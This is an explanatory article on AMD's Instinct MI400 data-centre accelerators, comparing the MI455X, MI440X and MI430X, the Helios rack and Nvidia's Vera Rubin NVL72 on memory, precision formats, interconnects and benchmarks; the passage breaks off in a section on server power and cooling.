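# AMD's Instinct MI400 accelerators: the MI455X, MI440X and MI430X and the markets they were made for

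## AI accelerators and the January 2026 announcement

The AMD Instinct MI400 series is a family of data-centre accelerators. An accelerator, or GPU, is a chip package that does many arithmetic operations in parallel. Data centres use accelerators to train and run AI models and to run scientific simulations. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), the American chip company closest to rivalling Nvidia in this market, presented the family as three products on 5 January 2026, in the opening keynote of the CES trade show in Las Vegas.

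AMD named a target market for each accelerator. The MI455X was for the largest AI operators, who would install 72 of them in each rack of AMD's Helios design. The MI440X was for companies that want to run AI on servers in their own facilities, and each server would hold eight. The MI430X was for high-performance computing (HPC), chiefly large scientific and engineering simulations, and for sovereign AI, which means AI computing controlled by a state or by institutions under its law.

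The MI440X was the only one of the three accelerators that was new at CES in January 2026. AMD had already named the other two in the autumn of 2025, and its release for the show called the MI440X the "latest addition" to the series (AMD, 2026). The new model completed a lineup based on product segmentation, which means selling several versions of one underlying design, each with the features that one group of buyers will pay for. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, defended this approach on stage in roughly those terms. According to the transcript in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), she credited AMD's way of building chips from parts for the ability to offer the "right compute for the right application".

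AMD says the three products differ in what kind of arithmetic they do fastest, how many of them work closely together, and what kind of building can power and cool them.

### Arithmetic and memory

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Running the model means multiplying inputs by parameters and adding the products, billions of times. Most of these multiplications don't depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them in parallel. An ordinary processor (CPU) has fewer, more versatile cores.

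Training sets a model's parameters by running the model over a huge body of data and adjusting them a little after each batch. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. In a footnote to a June 2025 release, AMD (2025) took 10^25 operations as typical for training a notable model. It calculated that a developer would need about 276 racks of the MI300X, an accelerator from 2023, to finish in a month. The calculation assumes that the hardware sustains 60% of its peak throughput, the most operations per second it could do in theory. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) point out in *AMD Advancing AI*, a technical analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that published peaks assume a clock speed that real chips cannot hold within their power limits.

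Accelerators keep a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the compute silicon. The MI400 series uses the HBM4 generation. Memory capacity, in gigabytes, limits how much of a model fits on one accelerator. Bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is the rate at which the arithmetic units can read data from this memory. If it is too low, the units sit idle while they wait for data.

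Memory bandwidth can limit a model's speed more than arithmetic does, as a rough calculation shows. HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI450 Is Coming In 2026 To Challenge NVIDIA's Vera Rubin* (2025) gives AMD's projections for the family's AI chip: 432 GB of memory, 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth and 40 PFLOPS (40 million billion operations per second) on four-bit numbers. A model with a trillion four-bit parameters takes up 500 GB, so it needs a second GPU. A somewhat smaller model that exactly filled the 432 GB would take 22 milliseconds to read once. If it used every parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote, one user could get at most about 45 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic, and the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators use this idle capacity by serving hundreds of users from each pass through memory. Many large models also have a "mixture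 of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. This reduces the amount of data read, but the whole model must still be stored.

AMD weights these resources in the formula behind its 2030 energy-efficiency goal. For training, the formula gives arithmetic 70%, memory bandwidth 10% and the links between GPUs 20%. For inference, the split is 45%, 32.5% and 22.5%. These weights are planning judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that memory matters about as much as arithmetic for inference and much less for training.

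The formula does not include memory capacity. Chen and colleagues consider it a critical advantage when a single server has to hold the whole model, but a lesser one in large installations that spread a model over many machines, where they rate bandwidth far higher. If they are right, capacity should matter more in an eight-GPU product than in a 72-GPU rack.

### Number formats, from FP4 to FP64

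In names such as FP4, FP8 and FP64, "FP" stands for floating point and the number is how many bits a chip uses for each value. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, and in the usual version of FP4 the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. FP64, or double precision, keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits.

Adding 0.5 to 4 four times gives 6 in FP64 but 4 in FP4, even though FP4 can represent 6. FP4 cannot represent 4.5, so each addition rounds back to 4.

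Chips that use short formats compensate for this by keeping running totals in a longer format. They also let a block of numbers share a scale factor, so the sixteen patterns can cover whatever range the block needs. Chen and colleagues report that AMD's previous generation shares one factor among 32 numbers, while Nvidia's own four-bit format shares one among 16. Software developers told them that the smaller block preserves a model's quality much better.

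AI models can work with heavily rounded numbers because each answer depends on so many parameters that small errors rarely change it. Simulations of airflow or a star are more sensitive to rounding because they advance in small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so errors can accumulate. heise online's *Back to basics* describes double precision as necessary for accurate physical simulation.

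Shorter number formats are less precise but faster. *AMD All-Set To Battle NVIDIA’s AI Dominance With Instinct MI400* (Mujtaba, 2025) includes a table, compiled from AMD's slides and other data, that lists the MI400 at 40 PFLOPS in FP4, 20 in FP8 and 10 in FP16. The rate doubles each time the format's length is halved. Chen and colleagues expected developers to train in FP8 and BF16 (a 16-bit format) and to run inference in FP8, FP6 and FP4.

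The circuits for all these formats share a limited chip area. Nvidia removed most of the double-precision matrix circuits from its B300 accelerator to make room for 1.4 times as many FP4 circuits. Chen and colleagues complained that AMD's CDNA 4 architecture, the one before the MI400's CDNA 5, still wasted area on double precision. Supercomputing centres need that precision, so AMD made separate chips for the two markets in the MI400 series. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*, the MI440X and MI455X concentrate on FP4, FP8 and BF16, while the MI430X also supports FP32 and FP64 in full. AMD stresses that the MI430X has dedicated circuits for double precision and so doesn't rely on emulation, which combines many lower-precision operations into one precise result.

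### Chiplets, links and physical forms

AMD can vary its products like this because an Instinct accelerator is a set of chiplets, small pieces of silicon that the manufacturer makes separately and joins in one package. Lithography machines limit how large a single piece can be, and a defect in a small piece wastes less silicon than a defect in a large one. Different pieces can also come from different manufacturing processes. The MI455X has 12 chiplets, made on 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, surrounded by 12 memory stacks of 36 GB each, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD’s EPYC Venice, Instinct MI455X, & Helios Hardware On Display* (2026).

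Every crossing from one chiplet to another takes power and area, and Chen and colleagues note that AMD saved both when it merged four base pieces into two for the MI350 generation. But a modular package also lets a designer replace one part and keep the rest. Matt Ramsay of AMD told investors, in the transcript of AMD's *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference* (2025), that the MI430 was made this way, with a different compute chiplet in place of the main one.

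Large models need many accelerators, which are connected in two ways. Scale-up links let GPUs share memory, while scale-out networking connects separate servers or racks. HotHardware reports that the AI chip has 3.6 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth per GPU, twelve times its 300 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth, so performance depends heavily on how many GPUs the scale-up links connect.

AMD marketed a rack of 128 previous-generation MI355X accelerators as a "rack-scale" product, but Chen and colleagues objected that it was sixteen eight-GPU servers in one cabinet. Scale-up links connected the GPUs within each server, but between servers each GPU could send only 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, where all 72 GPUs belong to one scale-up group, each could send 900 gigabytes per second, eighteen times as much. The gap slows mixture-of-experts models most, because they constantly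 send tokens to whichever GPU holds the right part of the model.

Accelerators reach buyers in three physical forms:

- A PCIe card plugs into an expansion slot of an ordinary server. It is the easiest to install, but the slot limits its power and its connection to other GPUs. AMD described none of the three CES products as a card.
- An eight-GPU server holds eight accelerator modules on a common board, with scale-up links among the eight. This was the standard unit of earlier Instinct generations. Some versions need only air cooling, which suits older buildings; the MI350X, at 1,000 watts, is one of them.
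- A whole rack, such as Helios, extends the scale-up group to dozens of GPUs, at the price of liquid cooling and, in the case of Helios, a double-width cabinet of nearly 7,000 pounds (about 3.2 tonnes).

AMD sells the chips and licenses a reference design, and hardware manufacturers sell the finished servers and racks. Reuters' *AMD shows off new higher performing AI chip at CES event* (2026) refers to racks "that the company is selling" to firms like OpenAI, but Ramsay had said bluntly a month earlier that AMD sells neither servers nor racks.

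### How the line-up came out

AMD first included the MI400 series in its public roadmap on 2 June 2024. It planned to release the series in 2026 and identified the architecture only by the placeholder name CDNA "Next" (AMD, 2024).

A year later, on 12 June 2025, Su previewed the series together with Helios. At that point it looked like a single chip. The event transcript (AMD, 2025) includes the 40 PFLOPS and 432 GB figures, but Su's presentation of the series does not mention versions for different markets. The guest was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, whose engineers had advised on the design. Altman praised the memory architecture for inference and recalled thinking that the planned specifications were impossible when he first heard them.

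AMD (2025) and the US Department of Energy revealed the second product, the MI430X, on 27 October 2025, when they announced two systems for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. One of these, the Discovery supercomputer, would use the MI430X, and the laboratory gave 2028 as its delivery date. The announcement, which Magazine Industry USA reprinted, first introduced the MI430X as "engineered specifically for sovereign AI and scientific computing".

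Two weeks later, on 11 November, AMD presented the two chips together at its Financial Analyst Day. In its blog post about the day, AMD (2025) assigned the MI455X to AI training and inference in Helios and the MI430X to a mix of sovereign AI and HPC. In another post on 19 November, AMD (2025) wrote that the MI430X has 432 GB of HBM4 and 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth, the same as the MI455X, and supports FP4, FP8 and FP64. AMD then announced the third chip, the MI440X, at CES. Tom's Hardware mistakenly described both the MI440X and the MI455X as newly disclosed, although AMD's Analyst Day post had already named the MI455X and described its role.

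The name "MI450" also has no consistent meaning in these documents. Su introduced it at an event in June 2025 as another name for the MI400 series. Four days later, *Advancing AI 2025*, by the market researchers Eastwood, Hines and colleagues (2025), listed "MI400 and MI450 GPUs" as though AMD planned both. AMD's main release for the November analyst day put "MI450 Series GPUs" in Helios in the body text but the MI455X there in a footnote (AMD, 2025). By December Ramsay was using MI450 for the whole portfolio, with the MI455 as its flagship and the MI430 as another version. At CES, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, showed a slide comparing the "MI450" with older Instinct chips, according to ServeTheHome's live notes (2026).

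In sources up to January 2026, "MI450" nearly always means the MI455X, the AI chip in Helios, rather than the MI450X, a separate product that AMD added later.

### What AMD specified and what it only described

AMD was much more forthcoming about one of the three chips than about the other two.

| Product | Buyer AMD had in mind | Figures given at CES | Figures AMD had already published |
|---|---|---|---|
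| MI455X | Largest AI operators | 320 billion transistors, 12 chiplets, 432 GB of HBM4, totals for the Helios rack | Memory bandwidth, peak throughput, link speeds |
| MI440X | Companies with their own data centres | Eight GPUs per server | None |
| MI430X | Supercomputing centres, sovereign AI | None | 432 GB of HBM4, 19.6 TB/s |

Even the MI455X figures were projections for hardware that AMD had yet to ship. Su promised up to ten times the performance of the MI355X. The same multiple had appeared in June 2025, with a footnote describing it as an engineering estimate "based on the design of a future" GPU.

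The announcement contained almost no checkable details about the MI440X. According to AMD's release, it handles training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a company's own data) and inference, in a compact form that "integrates seamlessly into existing infrastructure". Tom's Hardware adds that the server pairs the eight GPUs with one of AMD's coming "Venice" CPUs, and that AMD promised compatibility with a data centre's existing power and cooling. King's Bloomberg report, *AMD unveils new chip for corporate data centers, talks up demand*, describes the intended customers as smaller corporate data centres that keep their data in-house. None of these sources gives the memory capacity, bandwidth, throughput or power consumption, and whether the server can fit into existing buildings as promised depends mainly on its power consumption.

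It was unclear which of the other chips the MI440X resembled. AMD wrote in its release that it "builds on" the MI430X. The Reuters story, which Republic World's *AMD Announces Higher Performing AI Chips As Its Competition With Nvidia Intensifies* (2026) carries in full, followed this wording and called the MI440X a version of the chip planned for a US supercomputer. ServeTheHome thought it looked like a scaled-back MI455X, presumably with lower power consumption and perhaps fewer connections, and Tom's Hardware also grouped it with the MI455X as a low-precision part. The comparison with the MI455X makes more sense for the market AMD described, since a company running chatbots and document search on its own servers has little use for double precision. But it was an inference from the marketing, and AMD's launch announcement of July 2026 did not settle the question. The text in Hartware's *AMD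 Launches AMD Instinct MI400 Series GPUs for Frontier AI, HPC* (2026) covers the MI455X and the MI430X but not the MI440X.

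## The MI455X: a chip built for a 72-GPU rack

AMD designed the MI455X specifically for the Helios rack, and many of the chip's features are useful only in that rack. In a "rack-scale" system, a single scale-up group covers the whole rack, so every GPU can read and write every other GPU's memory directly.

A cabinet with nine eight-GPU servers also holds 72 GPUs, but they form nine separate scale-up groups. If GPU 1 needs data from GPU 40's memory in Helios, it sends a memory request through one switch. In the cabinet of servers, the two GPUs share no memory, so software must send the data as a message, out through one network card and in through another. AMD notes in its white paper on the CDNA 5 architecture that the eight-GPU systems in an MI355X rack typically communicate this way, using RDMA (remote direct memory access, in which network cards copy data between machines without involving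 the CPUs).

An MI455X can read its own memory at up to 23.3 TB/s, but it can receive data from other GPUs at no more than 1.8 TB/s, about a thirteenth of that rate. Software therefore still has to place most data in the memory of the GPU that will use it, even though each rack does have the 31 TB of shared memory that AMD advertises.

### The chip

Eight of the MI455X's twelve chiplets do the arithmetic. Taiwan's TSMC makes them on its 2-nanometre process and bonds them onto two larger base chiplets, which contain the cache (a small, fast memory) and the controllers for the HBM4 stacks. The last two chiplets handle all connections to the outside. Together, the twelve chiplets have 3,470 square millimetres of logic silicon, by far the most in any package on the market, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article on the July launch.

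The MI455X's peak FP4 throughput can be calculated from three numbers in *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). AMD disables two of the 34 processing units on each compute chiplet, which leaves 256 active units across the GPU. Each unit can do 65,536 four-bit operations per clock cycle, at up to 2.4 GHz. Multiplying the three numbers gives 40.26 PFLOPS.

The peak is 20.13 PFLOPS in FP8 and 5.03 in FP16. The FP16 figure is half of the 10 PFLOPS in the table that circulated in 2025, so going from 16 bits to 8 quadruples the rate rather than doubling it. Cozma and colleagues conclude that AMD redesigned the matrix circuits only for FP4 and FP8, and that the other formats gained only from wider processing units.

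AMD also addressed a weakness in its four-bit arithmetic by letting the MI455X share a scale factor among 16 numbers, as Nvidia does, as well as among 32. Shan and colleagues found code in AMD's software that runs Nvidia's format, NVFP4, directly on the new chip. They consider NVFP4 the emerging default for distributing four-bit models.

The 432 GB of HBM4 sit in twelve stacks, each with a 2,048-bit interface, twice as wide as in the previous generation. In June 2025 AMD advertised 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth per GPU, and at CES it still gave 1.4 PB/s for the rack, Tom's Hardware reported. By the July 2026 launch, the figures had risen 19%, to 23.3 TB/s per GPU and 1.67 PB/s per rack. Reading all 432 GB once now takes at least 18.5 milliseconds, down from 22.

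Another kind of memory disappeared from the design. Earlier roadmaps gave each GPU up to 1 TB of LPDDR, a slower and cheaper type, as a second tier. Shan and colleagues believe that AMD dropped it because memory was in short supply. (AMD later added a GPU with less HBM4, the MI450X, as a second option for the same rack.)

AMD also tried to make better use of the memory bandwidth by reducing how often the chip has to fetch the same data. The base chiplets hold 192 MB of cache, six times as much as the MI355X had at that level, with a combined bandwidth of 54 TB/s. A new "multicast" read fetches a block of numbers from the cache once and delivers copies to several processing units. This helps with matrix multiplication, because units that compute neighbouring parts of the result often need the same rows of the first matrix. AMD advertises up to four times the bandwidth from this. Cozma and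 colleagues point out that the copying happens after the data have left the cache, so it reduces the number of reads needed but doesn't make the cache or the HBM4 any faster.

### The rack

Helios consists of 24 trays. Eighteen are compute trays, each with four MI455X GPUs and one AMD "Venice" CPU, for a total of 72 GPUs and 18 CPUs. The CPUs schedule the work, prepare data and manage storage. The other six contain two Ethernet switches each. They sit in the middle of the rack, with nine compute trays above and nine below, which keeps the cables to the GPUs short.

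The cabinet is 1.2 metres wide and 1.3 metres deep. It follows Open Rack Wide, a double-width standard that Meta developed with the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes hardware designs. The extra width makes room for power, cooling and large trays, but operators of data centres laid out for conventional racks have to find the floor space.

The MI455X comes only in a liquid-cooled form. Coolant lines connect at the back of each tray as it slides in, and technicians can pull out a tray without draining the system or shutting down the rest of the rack. In a blog post on Helios, AMD estimates that the liquid captures about 89% of the rack's heat. The building's air cooling has to remove the rest.

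For traffic between racks (scale-out), each GPU can have up to three 800 Gbit/s network cards, which together carry 300 GB/s in each direction. That is six times what the MI355X had, and a sixth of the 1.8 TB/s each way that the MI455X has for traffic within the rack (scale-up). AMD's 2025 figures suggested a ratio of twelve to one because they compared scale-up bandwidth in both directions with scale-out bandwidth in one. Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to install only two cards per GPU, which would make the ratio nine to one.

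### The scale-up network

The links inside the rack are what make Helios a rack-scale system. Their bandwidth builds up as follows:

1. A lane carries 200 Gbit/s in each direction, and two lanes form a link of 400 Gbit/s.
2. Each GPU has 36 links. Together they carry 14,400 Gbit/s, which is 1,800 GB/s or 1.8 TB/s each way. AMD usually quotes 3.6 TB/s, the sum of both directions.
3. The rack has 12 switches, and each GPU connects three of its links to each of them.
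4. Each switch therefore has three links from all 72 GPUs, 216 in total, and can pass data from any GPU to any other in a single hop.

The MI355X had seven links of 153 GB/s each, or 1.07 TB/s in total, counting both directions. Its eight-GPU servers had no scale-up switches, so each GPU needed a direct link to each of the other seven. The MI455X's total is 3.6 TB/s, about 3.4 times as much. The increase is larger between any two GPUs, because two MI355Xs had only the 153 GB/s link that joined them. AMD designed the MI455X's switched network so that two GPUs can use the full 3.6 TB/s, more than 23 times as much, when nothing else needs it.

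When a program requests a transfer, circuits on the GPU split it into pieces and spread them over the links, so software does not have to choose the route. When hardware fails, the remaining links take over the traffic. AMD puts the loss of bandwidth at about 3% for one failed link, 8% for one switch and 17% for a switch tray. These figures match the share of the network lost, which is one link in 36, one switch in 12 or one tray in six. A failed GPU is more disruptive because the job using it has to restart from its last saved state. Operators can divide the rack into isolated groups so that other jobs keep running.

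AMD calls this scheme UALoE, short for Ultra Accelerator Link over Ethernet. UALink itself is an open industry standard for memory traffic between accelerators, and a rack-sized UALink network needs UALink switches. According to Shan and colleagues, those switches were on the way but would have come too late for Helios. UALoE sends the memory traffic over Ethernet lanes instead, so existing Ethernet switches can forward it.

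UALoE also differs from ordinary Ethernet networking because its interfaces handle only GPU-to-GPU memory transactions over short distances. AMD could therefore make their control logic and buffers much smaller than a full network card's and fit 36 links into one package. The links run AMD's own Infinity Fabric protocol, so the openness AMD advertises applies more to the lanes and switches than to the traffic they carry. The MI455X has native UALink connections, but it uses them only to reach its network cards.

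### What 72 linked GPUs add

A model with a trillion four-bit parameters, or weights, takes up about 0.5 TB. It fits in two MI455Xs, and eight have almost seven times as much memory as it needs. A buyer therefore doesn't need a 72-GPU rack to store such a model, and speed is a better reason to buy one. The table below compares Helios with a hypothetical group of eight MI455Xs, assuming that the software splits the model evenly and every GPU reads its share at the peak rate.

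| | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 3.5 TB | 31.1 TB |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 186 TB/s | 1,678 TB/s |
| Time to read 0.5 TB of weights once | 2.7 ms | 0.30 ms |
| Most tokens per second for one user, if each token needs every parameter | 373 | 3,355 |

The ninefold gain is an upper limit, because the GPUs also have to exchange intermediate results after each calculation step. Suppose the model has 60 layers, each layer needs two exchanges, and each exchange takes 5 microseconds. The exchanges then add 0.6 ms per token in both cases. The eight GPUs need 3.3 ms and the 72 need 0.9 ms, so the rack is less than four times as fast. For a model in which every token uses every parameter, it makes little sense to spread one copy over so many GPUs.

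Mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative blocks of parameters (the experts), gain more. One example is a trillion-parameter model with 256 experts per layer, where each token uses eight of them and each GPU serves 32 users at once. For simplicity, this example assumes that nearly all the parameters belong to experts and that tokens are spread evenly among them.

An eight-GPU group then processes 256 tokens at a time, one for each user. Each token goes to eight experts, so each expert receives eight tokens on average. Almost every expert receives at least one, so the group has to read nearly the whole 0.5 TB for those 256 tokens. The 72-GPU rack processes 2,304 tokens at a time, and each expert receives 72 on average, so each read of a parameter from memory serves nine times as many tokens.

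How much this matters depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic relative to how fast it reads memory. The MI455X can do about 1,730 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A byte holds two four-bit parameters, and each parameter needs a multiplication and an addition per token, so an expert would have to process about 430 tokens per read to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. The units reach 2% of their peak with eight tokens and 17% with 72. An operator could also give the smaller group more tokens to process by adding users, but each user's running record of the conversation takes up memory, and everyone would wait longer for the next token.

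The rack also saves memory. Nine separate eight-GPU groups would each need a copy of the model, 4.5 TB in all, while the rack needs only one. The 4 TB saved can hold more users' conversations, or longer ones.

These gains depend on the links that carry each token's data to its experts and back in every layer. Nvidia similarly argues for its own rack by calling all-to-all communication a critical requirement for DeepSeek-R1, a large open mixture-of-experts model. If each token's data in the example above consists of 7,000 one-byte numbers, a GPU with 32 users sends 1.8 MB per layer, or 108 MB over 60 layers. Sending this data to the experts over the MI455X's scale-up links takes 0.06 ms, a fifth of the time needed to read the weights. Over the single 400 Gbit/s network card of an MI355X, it would take more than 2 ms, about seven times as long as reading the weights. Even over the MI455X's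 own three network cards, it would take 0.36 ms.

Many operators spread experts across ordinary servers, but the network between the servers then limits their speed. In StorageReview's view, Nvidia's scale-up fabric was the only way to get top performance from widely spread experts for two generations, until UALoE caught up.

The case for the rack is simpler for training, which takes much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter because it stores gradients and running averages along with the weights. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 TB, which is far more than eight MI455Xs have but about half of Helios's memory.

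### Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72

Nvidia's competing product is the Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs (called Rubin) in one scale-up group. The two racks have similar published specifications, except in memory capacity.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory per rack | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
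| Peak FP8 per GPU | 20 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS |
| Scale-up bandwidth per GPU, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth per GPU, each direction | up to 2,400 Gbit/s | 1,600 Gbit/s |

AMD's 50% lead in capacity comes from having twelve memory stacks per GPU where Nvidia has eight. Its lead in bandwidth is only slight because Nvidia asked its suppliers for faster memory. Shan and colleagues calculate that each data pin runs at 10.7 Gbit/s on Rubin and 7.6 Gbit/s on the MI455X. Suppliers had trouble meeting Nvidia's target at first, which held up Rubin's production for a time. AMD's slower memory should be easier to obtain, though each GPU needs four more stacks.

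AMD leads in scale-out bandwidth only if customers order all three network cards. Shan and colleagues expect most racks to have two, which would put AMD level with Nvidia at 1,600 Gbit/s. Nvidia has more bandwidth between CPU and GPU. StorageReview lists 1.8 TB/s for the link between Nvidia's CPU and the two GPUs it serves. Each MI455X has 256 GB/s to a CPU that serves four.

The comparison of FP4 throughput is less clear. AMD claimed a 15% lead per GPU at the July launch, but TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* notes that Nvidia leads per rack on the published figures. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so the two statements can only both be true if they use different FP4 rates for the same Nvidia chip. AMD specifies Nvidia's "dense" rate in the footnotes to its product page, which doesn't count calculations that the hardware skips. That rate is the fairer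 basis for comparing circuits, but it omits any speed that Nvidia gains from shortcuts in practice. One such shortcut may be Rubin's ability to multiply directly with weights compressed to three bits. The MI455X has no equivalent in its matrix circuits, although AMD added an instruction that unpacks compressed four-bit weights just before the multiplication.

Shan and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that AMD's processor design is weaker than Nvidia's and that AMD makes up for it with quantity. AMD uses far more silicon than Nvidia, and more advanced silicon, for a lead of about 15% in FP8. The extra silicon raises AMD's costs, though buyers may not care how AMD gets its performance.

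AMD also claimed in July that Helios would produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin. According to a footnote, this was an estimate that AMD made by modelling both racks running Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. Futurum's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* also describes the launch comparisons as modelled by AMD. A measured result followed in the autumn.

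### The DeepSeek-R1 test

AMD ran DeepSeek-R1 on the MI455X in its own laboratory in October 2026 and published the result on 12 November. Each GPU produced 21,333 tokens per second. AMD claimed a lead of up to 30% over Nvidia's latest published result for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which implies about 16,400 tokens per second for each Nvidia GPU.

Both figures use the rules of MLPerf, a set of standard tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. Nvidia submitted its result to MLPerf Inference v6.1, where other participants can examine it, but AMD's number is a laboratory measurement that it did not submit, as Peddie (2026) stresses in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*. He advises buyers to compare the precision settings, system configurations and software versions before relying on AMD's number.

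The lead is larger than AMD's advantage in either peak FP4 throughput (15%) or memory bandwidth (6%). AMD's explanation is that Helios has 20% more memory bandwidth than Vera Rubin, and more scale-up bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026), a Russian trade report on the announcement. Neither claim matches the published specifications, which give both systems the same scale-up bandwidth. On its page for the MI430X, which has the same memory bandwidth as the MI455X, AMD lists Rubin at 22 TB/s and claims a lead of only 6%. A 20% lead would put Rubin at 19.4 TB/s, so AMD may have been comparing Helios with an Nvidia system whose memory ran below the advertised maximum.

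The larger memory may also have helped, because it lets each GPU work on more requests at once. Software is another possible cause. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that new software made the company's systems up to 1.6 times as fast in version 6.1 of the tests as in version 6.0, and that tuning continued after Nvidia submitted its results. AMD ran its test in October against an Nvidia result that had been public since September. AMD's 30% lead is smaller than the largest of those software gains, so it could disappear in the next round.

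AMD used MLPerf's "offline" scenario, in which the system receives all the requests at the start and may process them in any order and in batches of any size. The score is the total output per second. This suits jobs such as labelling a large archive overnight, but it doesn't show how quickly each user of a chatbot would get an answer. A GPU that produces 21,333 tokens per second would have the same offline score whether 200 users shared it and got about 107 tokens per second each, or 1,000 users shared it and got about 21 each.

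MLPerf also has a "server" scenario, in which requests arrive at irregular times and the system must respond within set limits. According to StorageReview, four racks of Nvidia's previous generation, the GB300 NVL72, running DeepSeek-R1 reached about 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, a drop of 38%. The drop for Helios might be larger or smaller, and it can't be worked out from AMD's offline figure.

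An offline score also does not measure electricity use. The cloud company CoreWeave measured both electricity use and responsiveness when it ran DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin rack. At the same speed per user, the rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a GB200 NVL72. That result compares two Nvidia products, so it does not contradict AMD's claim, but operators who are short of power will want the same measurement for Helios.

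The test questions come from collections of mathematics, science and programming problems. Most are short, and the model writes long chains of reasoning to answer them. The results are therefore weak evidence of performance on long documents, where the MI455X's extra memory might be an even greater advantage.

### Engineering criticisms

Shan and colleagues rate the MI455X highly as a chip and expect it to compete with Rubin. But they blame the design of its rack, particularly the signal quality, cabling and switches, for a slow start to production.

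Electrical signals at 200 Gbit/s weaken quickly in copper. Many signals from an MI455X would reach the switch too weak to read reliably, so Helios uses retimers, small chips that receive a faint signal and send out a clean copy. Shan and colleagues report that up to 85% of the scale-up connections need them, which takes more than 550 retimers per rack. Nvidia's equivalent wiring has none. The analysts suspect that AMD's transmitter circuits are worse than Nvidia's, or that having to support several protocols reduces their performance. Retimers add cost and power consumption, and technicians have to tune them when they bring up a new rack.

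The objection to the cabling concerns "flyover" cables, which run above a circuit board instead of through it. In the compute trays, up to 12 of them share a very flat space with coolant tubes and power cables. The switch trays are even more crowded. The rack's scale-up network needs 10,368 pairs of wires, and 1,728 of those pairs end in each switch tray, where flyover cables carry the signals on to the switches. Workers can damage these cables or connect them badly. Nvidia had trouble with similar cables in its GB200 and GB300 racks and designed the compute trays of Vera Rubin without them. Nvidia announced that change too late for AMD to do the same in Helios.

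AMD defends both choices in its technical blog post, without mentioning the critics. It argues that retimers leave a margin for variations in manufacturing, ageing and temperature, so that thousands of racks behave alike. Flyover cables lose less of the signal than circuit boards do, and AMD expects them to improve manufacturing yield. It says these benefits are "often more valuable to customers than minimizing component count".

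This reasonably explains why a rack with AMD's signal losses needs these parts, but not why Nvidia can do without retimers. AMD expects the cables to improve yields, while Shan and colleagues expect them to slow assembly and cause more faults. Both could be right if the boards become easier to make and the trays harder to put together. Neither side has published failure rates or assembly yields for Helios, which would be better evidence than either argument.

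AMD makes the GPUs, CPUs and network cards in Helios but has no scale-up switch of its own, so it buys Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, a general-purpose Ethernet switch. Helios uses 432 of each switch's 512 lanes and leaves about 16% idle, because the switch was not designed around 72 GPUs. Nvidia designs its own switches to match its racks exactly. Shan and colleagues are more concerned that engineers from two companies have to work together to find faults between a GPU and a switch, and that any delay at Broadcom also delays AMD.

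AMD presents the use of standard Ethernet switches as an advantage because the technology is mature and customers are not tied to a single supplier's proprietary hardware. In principle any company could make a switch for Helios, but in July 2026 only Broadcom sold one that was fast enough. Broadcom also supplied the retimers.

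## The MI440X: an eight-GPU server for existing data centres

Most companies cannot install a Helios rack, and few need 72 GPUs. AMD offered them the MI440X in eight-GPU servers, which they could run in their existing data centres, typically to keep their data in-house.

Lisa Su gave the MI440X one sentence in her CES keynote, promising training and inference in a compact server "designed for easy use in today's existing data center infrastructure", according to Rev's transcript. The server was to have one EPYC "Venice" CPU for all eight GPUs, and Tom's Hardware reported that it would need no changes to a building's power or cooling.

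One CPU is not many for eight GPUs. Helios has one Venice CPU for every four GPUs, and Dell's PowerEdge XE9785 has two older EPYC CPUs for eight MI355Xs, according to HotHardware's *Dell Announces PowerEdge AI Servers Fueled By AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs*. AMD may have thought one was enough because Venice, according to Su, has twice the memory and GPU bandwidth of its predecessor.

AMD gave no figures at CES for the MI440X's memory, speed or power consumption, and none appear to have come out since. Any estimate of what the server would need from a building has to start from figures for other accelerators.

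### Power and cooling in ordinary server rooms

A server turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so the room has to supply the power and remove the same amount of heat. In AMD's previous generation, the air-cooled MI350X uses 1,000 watts. The MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts in its liquid-cooled form, according to TechRadar's *AMD unveils puzzling new MI355X AI GPU*. The MI350P, a plug-in card that AMD launched in May 2026, uses 600 watts, or 450 in a reduced mode.

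CPUs, memory, network cards, drives, fans and power-supply losses add to this, and together they can use as much power as the accelerators. ServeTheHome's *The AMD Instinct MI350P is a HBM PCIe AI Accelerator* (2026) describes the largest MI350P servers as "10kW+" machines, although eight of the cards draw only 4.8 kW. The table below includes 4 kW for everything except the accelerators, but the actual figure might be anywhere from 2 to 6 kW.

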